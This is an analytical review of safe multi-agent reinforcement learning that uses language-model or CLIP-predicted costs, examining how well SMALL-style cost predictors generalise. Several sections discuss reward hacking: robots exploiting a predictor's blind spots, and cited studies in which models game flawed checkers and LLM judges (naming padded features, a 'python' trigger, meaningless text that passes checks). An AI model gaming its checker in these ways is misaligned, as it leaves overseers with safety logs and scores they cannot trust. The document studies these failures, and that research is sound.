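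The lava-filled One-Path map suggests that the experiments also used rules against lava that the paper doesn't print. If so, they covered at least two different bans. But the paper doesn't break down its results by rule, so they wouldn't show whether SMALL handled both equally well.

The robot task's 86 rules, both literal and figurative, also all ban blue circles and collisions. A predictor that always assigned a cost to blue circles would again be right about the hazards without using the text of the rules.

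However, some of the literal rules differ in meaning as well as wording. One is "Ensure no physical interaction with blue circular objects", and another is "Keep a safe buffer zone around blue circles". If a robot stops 0.2 metres from the edge of a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres, most people would say that it has obeyed the first rule and probably broken the second. The programmed count registers a violation under both, because the robot is only half a metre from the circle's centre. A judge that distinguished between the two rules would therefore be scored as less accurate.

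Some of the wording may also have appeared in the encoder's fine-tuning data, although Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning rules as a separate set. All three sentences in their example triplet also occur in the first two rules for the robot task. They may have made up the triplet only as an illustration, but if it is typical, the two sets share many sentences without being identical.

The preprint doesn't describe a separate list of rules for testing the trained robots either, so the robots probably faced the same wordings in training and evaluation. A proper test of new rules would take little work in the grid world, where only seven bans on terrain are possible. Researchers could train the agents on six of them and use the programmed cost to score them on the seventh.

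The highway task in the 2026 edition gives somewhat better evidence about new rules. As far as Wang and colleagues describe, the judging model wasn't trained on violations of any rule, so judging violations of the four traffic rules was a new task for it, and the cars' costs fell under all four. Fewer crashes could explain part of that drop. The Highway Code is public, so it may also have been in the model's general training data, which is less likely for a company's house rules.

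### The tears of the sky

Figures of speech are the hardest wordings on the list. "Stay away from the tears of the sky" suggests rain or puddles, but the simulated floor has flat blue circles, pale green vases and other robots instead. Somebody who knew this would probably pick the circles, which look a little like puddles, but nobody could tell without seeing the floor.

Other rules are harder still. The robots must "not chase after fallen stars" and must avoid "places where the sky touches the ground", which would normally mean the horizon. Only two of the 36 figurative rules contain the word "blue", and none mentions a circle.

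Wang and colleagues decided what these sentences mean when they wrote them. They explain that they designed all the rules, simple and abstract, around avoiding hazards, and their simulator applies the same test to each. A judge's answer is correct if it matches what they intended, even if other people would understand the rule differently. One could check how other people understand the rules by showing twenty of them a picture of the floor and asking which object each rule forbids. If eighteen chose the circles, the programmed count would reflect a common reading. If half answered that nothing in the picture fits, it would be hard to call driving through a circle a violation.

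A judge can also get these rules right without solving the riddle. Each rule tells the robot to avoid something, and the descriptor labels the blue circles "Hazard Zones", so guessing that the rule refers to the hazard gives the right answer for all 36 figurative rules. Testing on a floor with two kinds of hazard, only one of which the riddle bans, would show whether the judge understands the rule or is guessing.

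When an office manager says "Keep away from the mess by the lift," the meaning depends on what the manager was looking at, and by the next morning there may be a different mess or none. A new employee would ask which mess was meant, but SMALL has no step for asking, since the condensing model always turns the sentence into some rule. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous and conflicting rules as a topic for future work.

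### Tests with a single agent

Dong and colleagues used far more varied rules. Their predictor TTCT, which compares a whole run with a text, learned from over 200 rules of four types. Some limit how often an agent may touch something, some forbid a sequence of events, and some set a minimum distance. The fourth type requires arithmetic. In one such rule, the agent has 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, and must not die.

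TTCT was tested on a randomly chosen fifth of its pairs of runs and rules, which had been set aside for this purpose. It caught 98% of the violations in these pairs, and 81% of its flags were correct. Its AUC was 0.98, which means that a randomly chosen violation had a 98% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen case of permitted behaviour. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

They also report an accuracy of 98%, but this seems high partly because few of the pairs were violations. The figures imply about 2 misses and 23 false alarms for every 100 violations. If those 25 errors make up 2% of all the pairs, only about 8% of the pairs were violations, and a predictor that always answered "no violation" would have been right about 92% of the time.

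A random split of this kind tests new runs under familiar rules. If a rule occurs in ten pairs, the chance that all ten end up in the test set is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Nearly every rule in the test set must therefore have occurred in training too. The wording was also familiar, because a program generated the texts from templates. A test of new rules would have to leave some rules out of training entirely. For example, a predictor could be trained on limits of three, five and eight steps on lava, then tested on a limit of seven. This would help show whether it had learned to count steps or only to recognise runs with three, five or eight of them.

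Dong and colleagues tested TTCT in a second environment, LavaWall, without training it further. In LavaWall, the agent must pass through a single gap in a wall of lava to collect its reward. An agent trained there on TTCT's predicted costs broke the rules about as rarely as one trained on true costs. Dong and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer to an environment with different hazards, but LavaWall is the same type of grid with a new layout, and lava was already one of the three hazards in the original. The result is decent evidence that the predictor works in new situations of a familiar kind.

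Run length also affects TTCT's AUC, which in the original grid rose as runs got longer, then fell slightly once they passed a certain length. Dong and colleagues think the part of the model that processes the run has trouble with very long ones. They set the length to 200 steps for training, which a delivery robot taking one step per second would complete in under four minutes. To apply a rule about what happened earlier that day, the model would have to process many more steps.

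Anwar and colleagues reported that the constraints they inferred from demonstrations also held for agents with different rewards, in a test where the rule and the place stayed the same. But their network takes the state and the action as numbers, and a robot with six motors instead of two produces a different list of numbers. The network can be reused only if it relies on something both robots share, such as position. SMALL might have an advantage here, because "Blue hazard zone, 0 m" means the same thing for any robot whose descriptor can produce it.

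### A camera signal and its explanation

Two papers by the same researchers, published three months apart in 2026, show how hard it is to establish that a learned signal works in a new setting, and why. Cameras seem to help with new environments because a predictor that takes images as input can accept one of a hospital corridor as easily as one of an office.

In June, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used CLIP, the model that compares images with texts, to score each camera frame of a simulated drive against captions of safe and dangerous driving. The score for the safe captions gave the car a small bonus reward. The score for the dangerous ones entered the update of the multiplier:

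new λ = max(0, λ + η₁ (measured cost − d) + η₂ (average danger score − τ)),

where η₁ and η₂ are step sizes and τ is a reference level. The CLIP scores only supplement the simulator's true cost, so even a perfect result would not have shown that cars can learn safely without one.

Tetteh and Fleming said the method works by anticipating danger. A simulator registers a collision only when it happens, whereas CLIP could detect the danger moments earlier, so λ would rise sooner. As evidence, they showed one run in which the danger score rose several steps before a collision. They also reported fewer catastrophes (episodes with a cost of more than four times the budget) in what they called held-out traffic scenarios at the Medium level of the MetaDrive driving simulator.

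Their September paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, repeats the comparison with more training runs and test episodes. Each cell shows the share of catastrophic episodes without and with the CLIP signals.

| MetaDrive level | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

There was no longer a benefit at Medium, but there was now one at Hard. At Easy, the signals seem to have made things worse. Tetteh and Fleming also compared two sets of runs trained separately with the same settings, and the catastrophe rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. With so much variation between training runs, a benefit at only one level is weak evidence that a method generalises.

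The test scenarios were not held out either. According to the June paper, MetaDrive selects a scenario by dividing the seed by the number of scenarios and taking the remainder. Tetteh and Fleming tested on seeds from 10,000 upwards, and raised the number of scenarios from 100 to 10,000 to keep the test scenarios separate from the training ones. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 leaves a remainder of 0, so the first test seed selects scenario 0, which is in the training pool. In September they acknowledged that every test seed selects a scenario from that pool. The cars may not have driven all 10,000 scenarios during training, so some of the test roads could still have been new to them, though they were the same kind of road.

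The explanation has less support than the results. In September, Tetteh and Fleming checked whether any of the CLIP scores rise in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision in a simulated car race. They calculated 96 AUCs for different scores, policies and time spans. All were below 0.5, and the scores were on average lower before a collision. Counting the steps since the start of the episode predicted collisions better, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.61. They didn't run this test in MetaDrive, so CLIP might still give some warning there.

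Even a perfect warning could not have worked as described. The update uses the average danger score over a whole batch of driving, and an average doesn't preserve whether the danger came before the collision or after it. The term was also tiny. With a step size of 0.01, a typical average of 0.624 and a reference level of 0.5, it comes to

0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5) = 0.00124,

while the measured cost typically differed from the budget by about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the term and recalculated λ from their training logs, it changed by less than 0.0004 in every run.

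The bonus reward is therefore the main remaining difference between the two groups of cars, and it may have made the cars that received it less active. At the Hard level, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP signals had no cost and hardly any reward, compared with 5.2% of episodes without them.

In the car race, too, the bonus had misled the researchers. In June they reported that their main method earned a return of 31.8 on the hardest track, where safe learning algorithms without CLIP earned almost nothing. They took this as a sign that the car was making progress. In September, the reward from the track alone came to 0.06, and none of the 20 policies they tested completed any of the route's seven stages. The bonus at each step is a tenth of a point multiplied by the CLIP score. With a score of around 0.6, a car collects about 60 points in 1,000 steps without making progress, and the gate in the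 main method reduced this to about half.

The September paper is a candid correction, but it doesn't cite the June paper, so a reader who finds only the June paper could easily mistake its expectation for an established result.

In methods like SMALL, safer behaviour in a new setting doesn't show that the predictor detected the hazards there, so researchers have to compare its output directly with the true violations. A predictor failure would also matter more in SMALL. Tetteh and Fleming's cars still learned from every collision the simulator registered, so an uninformative danger score had little effect on λ. In SMALL, the predicted cost is the only safety signal, so nothing else would raise λ if that cost stopped responding to violations in a new building.

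### Better judges

Defenders of predicted costs can reply that the tests used weak models. GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B are all old or small, and language models have improved a great deal. A current large model would probably interpret "the tears of the sky" more reliably and be less likely to mistake permission to walk on lava for a ban.

This is plausible, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in Lou and colleagues' test, which is weak evidence for it. But neither edition of the SMALL paper compares judges.

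In June, Tetteh and Fleming also replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a much larger model, and found no improvement in safety. They later described this as an unmatched comparison, so it is weak evidence that size doesn't help.

Anyone with access to a judge could measure how sensitive it is to wording in the grid world. The descriptor's four templates produce only eight different texts: one for a safe tile, one for standing on each of the three hazards, one for standing next to each of them, and one for standing next to a ball. Pairing each text with each of the 77 different rules gives 616 queries, about as many as in a single training episode. Leaving collisions aside, the correct answer is "yes" for the text about standing on water and "no" for the other seven, however the rule is worded.

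The results would show which wordings the judge gets wrong. If it answered "yes" for standing on lava under 10 of the 77 rules, its false alarm rate for lava would be 13%. Researchers could then drop the phrase "Hazard detected!" from the descriptions, or change "Agent is on a water tile" to "The robot is standing in water", and measure how much the error rates change. Wang and colleagues report no such figures in either edition.

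The ablation without the descriptor comes closest to testing whether the cost predictor generalises, because it changed the format of the text. However, its results were too noisy to be conclusive and don't isolate the predictor's errors.

Even without programmed costs, disagreement between wordings of a rule puts a lower bound on a judge's error rate. Suppose a judge answers the same question about the same description under 77 wordings of one rule, and answers "yes" 70 times and "no" 7 times. Whichever answer is right, at least 7 of the 77 are wrong, an error rate of at least 9%. Full agreement wouldn't show that the judge is right, since it can give the same wrong answer 77 times.

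A better language model judge would help least when its input lacks the necessary information. No model can detect collisions that the grid world's descriptor leaves out, or identify which mess by the lift the manager meant.

Running a large model is also expensive, since ten million training steps with two robots would take 20 million queries. A company could have a large model label a sample of situations and train a small model to predict those labels, much as Qu and colleagues did with scores for recorded driving. The small model, rather than the large one, would then have to handle the doormat, the carpet and the hospital.

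## How violations can go undetected

A cost predictor that misjudges a doormat or a carpet can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm. A reader can't tell from the log of predicted costs alone how often each error happened, and a low total is good evidence of safety only if the predictor missed few violations.

Take a yes-or-no cost, as in the threshold method of Lou and colleagues. At step t, the true cost c_t and the predicted cost ĉ_t are each either 1 or 0. The difference c_t − ĉ_t is then 1 for a missed violation, −1 for a false alarm, and 0 when the two agree. Adding up the differences over a run gives

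true cost = predicted cost + missed violations − false alarms.

The office manager's log showed four violations. If the predictor made no mistakes, the robots drove over wet floors four times. If it missed nine other violations and one of the four was a false alarm, they drove over wet floors 4 + 9 − 1 = 12 times. The log would be the same in both cases.

False alarms only make the robots look less safe than they are, so the true cost can never exceed the predicted cost plus the missed violations. A low predicted cost therefore shows that the robots are safe only if we know that the predictor missed few violations. In Lou and colleagues' grid world, the predictor caught 98% of the real violations. A manager could rely on a log of its predictions as long as training the robots didn't change that share.

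### What training does to the errors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that untrained robots drive over wet floors 50 times a day. In 49 of these cases the puddle is in the open, and the predictor always flags it. In the other case the puddle is under a doormat, and the predictor never flags it because the description mentions only the doormat. The predictor's recall is therefore 98%. The robots then train on the predicted costs.

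| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings of open puddles, always flagged | 49 | 0 |
| Crossings of wet doormats, never flagged | 1 | 20 |
| Predicted cost | 49 | 0 |
| True cost | 50 | 20 |
| Recall | 98% | 0% |

The doormat crossings increase because they score well in training. If each shortcut across a wet floor gains a robot 1.2 in reward and λ, the weight on cost, is 1.5, then crossing an open puddle, with a predicted cost of 1, scores 1.2 − 1.5 × 1 = −0.3. Crossing a wet doormat, with a predicted cost of 0, scores 1.2 − 1.5 × 0 = 1.2. Raising λ lowers the score for the open puddle but doesn't change the score for the doormat. The crossings can increase even if the robots have no information about the predictor, because they try slightly different routes and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

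The harm comes from the log showing complete success while the robots still cross 20 wet doormats a day, not from the fall in recall itself. If the robots had gone on crossing only one wet doormat a day, recall would also have dropped to zero, but the true cost would have fallen from 50 to 1, an excellent result. Even with 20 crossings, the robots break the rule less than half as often as before. But with a budget of 5, the update rule would lower λ until the robots also crossed about five open puddles a day, raising the true cost to 25.

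The example also depends on the predictor making the same mistake every time. If it missed 2% of all crossings at random, the average predicted cost of a crossing would be 0.98 wherever it happened, and the robots would have no kind of violation with a lower predicted cost to switch to. Recall before training would be 98% in both cases, so a company couldn't tell from recall alone which kind of error its predictor makes.

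Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, find the same distinction in 58 studies of imperfect checkers, mostly programs or language models that score another language model's answers during training. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but wrong acceptances that the model could learn to trigger sometimes ruined it, even when they were rare at first. In one experiment they describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model produced it early in training. By the same logic, robots would hardly ever discover a wet doormat at the end of a corridor where they have no deliveries.

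### Evidence from other learned signals

Researchers described the general problem, reward hacking, well before anyone trained teams on predicted costs. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward unhackable if increasing it can never reduce the true reward. They prove that across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. Leaving terms out of the reward usually doesn't help, and a predictor that never flags wet doormats has in effect left out a term. The proof shows that a harmful policy exists, but not that training will find it.

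Agreement between the substitute signal and the true one in ordinary behaviour gives limited protection. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports reward hacking in environments where the substitute and true rewards were clearly positively correlated, though the correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic control. Higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes, but a policy that optimizes for speed can leave commuters worse off than typical human driving does. The correlation in ordinary driving is weak evidence about situations that ordinary drivers rarely enter, and training can lead a policy into those situations.

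Observing this requires knowing the true score of every answer during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) obtains these scores by using programs that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A language model had to name the features that led to each decision, and the researchers could compute the right answer exactly. They then trained the model on scores from deliberately flawed checkers.

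One flawed checker tested only whether the features the model named were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra features. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case naming eight features when only three had determined the decision. The checker's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.87.

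Checkers that scored answers too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that scored them too harshly, when both made the same amount of error in ranking answers. A generous checker corresponds to a cost predictor that misses violations. In replications with other models and settings, the flawed checker did damage in all ten runs, and the damage was clear in seven. The size of the damage varied, and the researchers could not explain why.

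*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a weaker judge's errors during training. The judge graded medical answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied as the model trained. The panel rejected about 39% of these verdicts at first and about 64% by the end. Training with a stronger judge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

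A judge that scores well on a fixed test can also be fooled during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a judge fine-tuned to check mathematical answers did well on such a test, but the model it was scoring during training learned to pass its checks with a single opening bracket or a long stretch of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed. The same judge without fine-tuning didn't have this problem.

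Agents trained with SMALL have much less room for tricks of this kind. They can't write to the judge, because the descriptor writes all the text, and in the grid world it can produce only eight different messages. If the judge flags the message about standing on water under every wording of the rule, agents can't stand on water undetected. If it misses the violation under some wordings, the policy could learn to cross water only under those, because it receives the rule's embedding. In the robot task, the descriptions contain distances and several objects, so there are many more combinations that the judge could get wrong.

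Lou and colleagues' 98% figure is somewhat reassuring because they measured it while running their method, but they don't state at which stage of training. For robots in general, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, calls the question of how far one can optimise against a learned checker "largely undeveloped".

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) provides the closest evidence from teams of agents. Its agents learn mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts both what will happen next and what it will cost. Unlike SMALL, this method trains its cost predictor on true costs. The researchers compared predicted with real costs in 18 training runs. Some runs used battles in the computer game StarCraft, where losing a unit is a cost, and others used simulated robots that had to obey a speed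 limit. The predictions were too low in 17 runs, by about a third in the two cases for which the paper gives percentages.

In the StarCraft case, though, the cost predictor itself accounted for less than 1% of the real cost. The world model's errors were mostly in predicting where the agents would end up. SMALL avoids this error because it scores situations that the agents have actually reached, so the figure of one third doesn't apply to it.

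Action selection may still contribute to such underestimates. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), optimisation amplifies a model's errors because it picks the actions with the most favourable predictions. Suppose three routes each have a true cost of 3, and the predictor estimates their costs as 2, 3 and 4. The predictions are right on average, but a robot that takes the route with the lowest predicted cost will incur a cost of 3 instead of the predicted 2.

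Dangerous states can look safe to an agent even when the costs are correct. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) examines the value function, the network that forecasts future cost. If this network underestimates the cost of dangerous states, the agent moves toward them. SMALL trains such a network on predicted costs, so its underestimates would add to the errors from violations the judge misses.

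### Violations that cost too little

SMALL can also understate the true cost when the judge makes no mistakes at all, because it gives each flagged violation a graded score. If the score is 0.4, a budget of 10 permits 25 violations, ignoring discounting. The equation for yes-or-no costs then needs another term:

true cost = predicted cost + missed violations + shortfall on flagged violations − cost of false alarms,

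where the shortfall is 1 minus the score, added up over the real violations that the judge flagged. With 25 violations at 0.4 and no errors by the judge, this gives 25 = 10 + 0 + 25 × 0.6 − 0. Recall and precision are both 100%, so neither would reveal the problem.

A score of 0.4 is plausible because Lou and colleagues use 0.4 as the threshold for a violation in their grid world, though with a different encoder. Wang and colleagues don't report the scores that SMALL assigns to real violations.

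If every violation scored 0.4, the user could simply lower the budget from 10 to 4. Unequal scores are harder to correct. Suppose a rule bans blue zones and green vases, and the judge flags both without fail, but a violation scores 0.8 for a zone and 0.1 for a vase. If a shortcut gains 0.3 in reward and λ is 0.78, then

through a zone: 0.3 − 0.78 × 0.8 ≈ −0.32

through a vase: 0.3 − 0.78 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22.

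Training would discourage the robots from entering zones and encourage them to knock over vases. It discourages a violation that scores 0.1 only slightly more than one that the judge fails to detect.

Shmueli and Shperberg guard against uniformly underestimated costs by setting λ from the measured cost of real episodes. They also rescale the cost estimates in each batch to a standard size before updating the policy, so multiplying all predicted costs by 0.4 changes nothing once the value function has adjusted. In battles between two groups of eight soldiers, they tested setting λ from predicted costs instead. λ ended at 0.22 rather than 0.54, and the average cost was 2.49 rather than 2.05, with the same share of battles won. The difference in cost is in the expected direction but is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

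Using measured true costs to update the penalty weight λ can't correct a violation whose predicted cost is zero. Shmueli and Shperberg show this with an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action, with no reward and no cost, and an unsafe action, with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. If the predictor gives both actions a cost of 0, the agent compares 0 − λ × 0 with 1 − λ × 0 and always chooses the unsafe action. The measured cost stays above a budget of zero, so λ rises forever, but the agent's choice never changes. Anyone monitoring λ would at least notice a problem. SMALL updates λ using only predicted costs, so even this warning would be absent.

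### Two conjectures about beating true costs

Agents trained on predicted costs have sometimes done better than agents trained on true ones, and researchers explain this in nearly opposite ways. Lou and colleagues suggest that their predictor may have wrongly flagged risky but permitted actions as violations, "like walking on the edge of the cliff", so the agents learned to avoid such actions and broke the rule less often.

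In the 2024 preprint on SMALL, Wang and colleagues suggest that their predictor wrongly accepted some risky but rewarding actions, such as driving close to a hazard. They add that this may encourage bold strategies, "even if it means breaking the rules". They present this as a strength, which is surprising for a safety method, and the 2026 edition leaves the claim out.

Neither group tested its explanation. Both could be right, because they fit different results. False alarms could explain why Lou and colleagues observed fewer violations. Wrong acceptances could explain higher rewards, but would normally lead to more violations. Wang and colleagues write only that their agents occasionally "outperform others", without specifying whether in reward or cost.

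Indirect evidence supports caution as the explanation in Lou and colleagues' case, because their predictor's false alarms outnumbered its missed violations by about five to one. Dong and colleagues found that their agents' advantage disappeared when the predictor stopped assigning small costs to steps leading up to a violation. The evidence is weaker for SMALL. Removing the judge's verdict made its robots overcautious, which shows that costs near hazards can have this effect, but the full method uses the verdict to prevent it. Costs set too low could also make robots bold, even with no wrong acceptances, and with three training runs per method, the occasional wins could be luck.

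Researchers with a simulator could settle the question by recording the true and predicted costs at every step and counting missed violations and false alarms near hazards. They should include runs by agents trained on true costs, because agents trained on predicted costs learn to avoid whatever triggers a false alarm and may produce hardly any by the end of training.

A stronger test would correct one kind of error at a time and train new agents on the result, with every flagged violation costing 1 to exclude underpricing:

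| Cost used in training | If false alarms explain fewer violations | If misses explain higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost, uncorrected | Fewer violations than with true costs | Higher reward than with true costs |
| Predicted cost without the false alarms | The advantage disappears | The advantage remains |
| Predicted cost with the misses added | The advantage remains | The advantage disappears |

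The kind of error a predictor makes matters to anyone who would use these methods outside a simulator. An overcautious predictor wastes some of the robots' time, but one whose good results come from missed violations is unsafe, and its rewards will look best where it misses the most violations.

### Grading with the training predictor

In the doormat example, a company that evaluates its robots with the same predictor that trained them will see the predicted cost fall from 49 to 0. It would see the same curve if the robots had learned to avoid every violation. Testing them on new days or routes won't help, because the predictor will still fail to flag wet doormats.

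A programmed count spared the published results for SMALL this weakness, but the office has no such count.

*No Free Checker* recommends scoring each run twice, once with the training checker and once with a panel of checkers the policy never encountered. A policy that has learned only to satisfy its own checker should pass the first test and fail the second. This works to the extent that the checkers miss different violations. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, carry only about as much information as two independent votes. If each judge missed a violation 20% of the time, nine independent judges would all miss it about once in two million cases, while two would both miss it once in 25.

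With SMALL, a panel of judges could be worse than that. If all nine judges receive the descriptor's text, and it describes a wet doormat only as a "doormat", they will probably all be wrong. An independent check needs information about the floor that doesn't come from the descriptor, for example from a person who watches recordings.

### Blind spots in programmed costs

The same objection applies to ordinary safe learning. Researchers who train a team with MAPPO-Lagrangian on a programmed cost usually also use that cost to report how safe the team is. If the code leaves out a hazard, the agents can learn to exploit the omission and still get a perfect safety score. The equation at the start of this section also covers this case if the programmed cost replaces the predicted one and the true cost is the violations that people had in mind.

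*Towards Safe World Models* calls it a specification error when the cost omits a hazard, and points out that no simulation of the cost can reveal the omission. SMALL's evaluation may contain such an error, if the preprint's main text is right that the count for the robot task leaves out collisions. Agents can also game a program even when it is exact. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic test in which models had to find a general rule, but the program checked only the labels that the rule should produce. One trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule in up to 74% of the hard tasks.

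Programmed costs are still easier to check and repair than a language model's judgments. For example, a program might set the cost to 1 if a robot is less than one metre from a zone. The code makes a single comparison, so if it gives the right result at 0.99 and 1.01 metres, it will be right at every other distance. A language model that answers correctly at those two distances could still be wrong at half a metre, or after somebody rewords the rule. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which proposes testing checkers for wrong acceptances before training starts, cautions that finding none in the generated cases doesn't mean there are none elsewhere. This is also true of programs, but an engineer can read a program and add a missing hazard without disturbing the checks that already work.

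Language models may also make more mistakes than programmed checkers about what they do cover. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a programmed checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Mathematics suits programs unusually well, and a language model might make fewer mistakes than a program with an open-ended rule like "Stay away from anything that could damage you". With SMALL, though, that advantage would be limited to hazards that the descriptor reports, and the judge could still miss some of those.

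## What changes when several agents share a rule

Even a perfect judge would miss some violations or raise false alarms in SMALL, because each query describes the surroundings of only one robot. Suppose an office has a corridor with a bend, and the rule is "At most one robot in the corridor." Robot A is in the corridor and can't see robot B, which may be around the bend or in the kitchen. A's sensors return the same numbers in both cases, so the descriptor produces the same text, perhaps "In the corridor. No robots in view." If the judge reports no violation, it misses the one that occurs when B is around the bend, and if it reports a violation, it raises a false alarm when B is in the kitchen.

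The judge could guess based on how often B is in the corridor when A is. If that is 10% of the time, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time but misses every violation. A fixed cost of 0.1 whenever A is in the corridor would be right on average, but it would teach A to use the corridor less often, regardless of where B is. It would also become too high as soon as B learned to wait in the kitchen.

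Adding up the robots' costs doesn't solve the problem. Let x_A be 1 if robot A is in the corridor and 0 otherwise, and define x_B in the same way. The true cost is x_A × x_B. If neither robot can see the other, the total that SMALL computes has the form f(x_A) + g(x_B). The rule permits three of the four cases, so a correct total must satisfy

f(0) + g(0) = 0, f(1) + g(0) = 0, f(0) + g(1) = 0.

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives f(1) + g(1) = 0. So if the total is right in all permitted cases, it is also zero when both robots are in the corridor.

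### Which rules one robot's view can settle

Collisions also involve two robots, but they happen at close range, where each robot can usually detect the other. SMALL can detect violations of a rule about several robots if each violation appears in the description of at least one robot that broke the rule.

| Rule | What the judge needs to know | Does one robot's description suffice? |
|---|---|---|
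| Stay out of blue zones | Where this robot is | Yes |
| Don't collide | How close the nearest robot is | Yes, if the descriptor reports other robots |
| Keep left unless overtaking | This car's lane and the cars near it | Mostly |
| At most one robot in the corridor | Where every robot is | No, unless the robots can see each other |
| No two robots more than five metres apart | The distance between every pair | Not always |
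| At most two robots charging at once | How many robots are charging | No, unless the chargers are all in view |

The first three rows are typical of LaMaSafe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 edition that it mainly covers "local and pairwise constraints", and they leave team formations, shared resource limits and traffic-flow norms to future work.

The fifth row is a simple formation rule. Suppose three robots stand in a line, four metres apart, and each can see five metres. The two end robots are eight metres apart, which breaks the rule, but each sees only the middle robot, which is at a permitted distance. The middle robot's description lists one robot four metres to the north and another four metres to the south, so a judge could work out that the end robots are eight metres apart. But the judge in the preprint has to decide whether that particular robot has violated the rule,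 and the middle robot hasn't.

### Describing the whole team

The obvious remedy is to give the judge a description of every robot, such as "Robot A: in the corridor. Robot B: in the corridor." This is easy in a simulator, where MAPPO already uses information about the whole team. In a real office, the robots would have to send their positions to a central computer while they learn.

The texts get longer, though. If each robot's description takes 20 words, a team of four needs 80. Asking about each robot separately, with the full team text each time, makes the judge process 320 words per step instead of 80. Asking one question about the whole team takes 80 words and a single query, so it could take less computation than the present method.

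The single question is probably harder to answer, because the judge may have to count robots or compare positions from different parts of the text, and SMALL's current judge is a very small model. The similarity score could also be less reliable, because one embedding would have to represent a description of four robots' surroundings in which perhaps only one sentence matters. An engineer could help the judge by having the descriptor count the robots in each corridor, but would have to anticipate that someone will want a rule about corridors.

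Even if the cost is correct during training, A can't see around the bend afterwards. The robots could still learn a fixed arrangement, in which A uses the corridor and B always takes the long way round. To take turns, they need a timetable or some information about each other. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that most existing methods for constrained teams use independent policies, which fail to capture complex interactions. In its method, each agent's policy also depends on the states and policies of agents within a set number of links in a network. The same compromise might work for the judge's texts, which could describe a robot and its neighbours instead of the whole team, but for the corridor rule, robots at opposite ends would have to count as neighbours.

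### Which robot to charge

SMALL predicts a separate cost for each robot, so if a judge reports only that the team has broken the rule, somebody has to decide how to divide the cost among the robots.

Suppose robot A has been in the corridor for a minute when robot B drives in. Giving each robot a penalty of 1 counts a single violation twice and penalises A for B's move. Giving each a penalty of 0.5 makes the total right but still penalises A. Penalising only B seems fairest, but it requires a record of who entered first, which the current state alone doesn't include.

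Another option is to assign each robot a cost equal to the difference it makes, which is the team's cost with the robot present minus the cost without it. If the team's cost is 1 for any violation, then with two robots in the corridor, removing either one ends the violation, so each robot's cost is 1. With three robots, removing any one leaves two and the rule is still broken, so each robot's cost is 0, although the crowding is worse. Setting the team's cost to the number of robots above the limit fixes this. The team's cost with three robots is then 2, removing one reduces it to 1, and each robot's cost is 1.

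A shared cost, like the one Zheng and colleagues use for robots carrying a load together, doesn't have to be divided among the robots. But in a team of ten, a careful robot then receives the same penalties as the one that keeps breaking the rule, so learning which actions cause violations takes more experience.

Because SMALL queries the judge separately about each robot, a collision may add to the cost of both robots, one or neither. Suppose a robot with sensors only at the front reverses into a parked robot that faces it. The parked robot's description includes another robot very close by, but the reversing robot's description doesn't. If the judge flags the collision, the parked robot gets a cost and the robot that hit it gets none. The judge might also answer "no" because the parked robot did nothing wrong, in which case neither robot gets a cost.

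The programmed count is also ambiguous. The preprint assigns a cost of 1 "to the agents involved" in a collision, which could mean 1 in total or 1 for each robot. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 10 would allow ten collisions under the first reading and five under the second.

### How errors and effort add up

The judge answers 2,000 questions in a two-robot episode of 1,000 steps. If it wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of them, it raises about 20 false alarms. In the Ant task, robots trained with SMALL committed about 6 violations per episode by the programmed count. A judge that caught all 6 and raised 20 false alarms would be right about 99% of the time, but only 23% of its flags would be real violations.

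| Robots | Questions per episode | False alarms at 1% | Pairs that could collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 40 | 6 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 45 |

Asking about the whole team at once would keep the number of questions at 1,000, however many robots there are. False alarms would then stay at about 10, as long as the longer text didn't raise the error rate.

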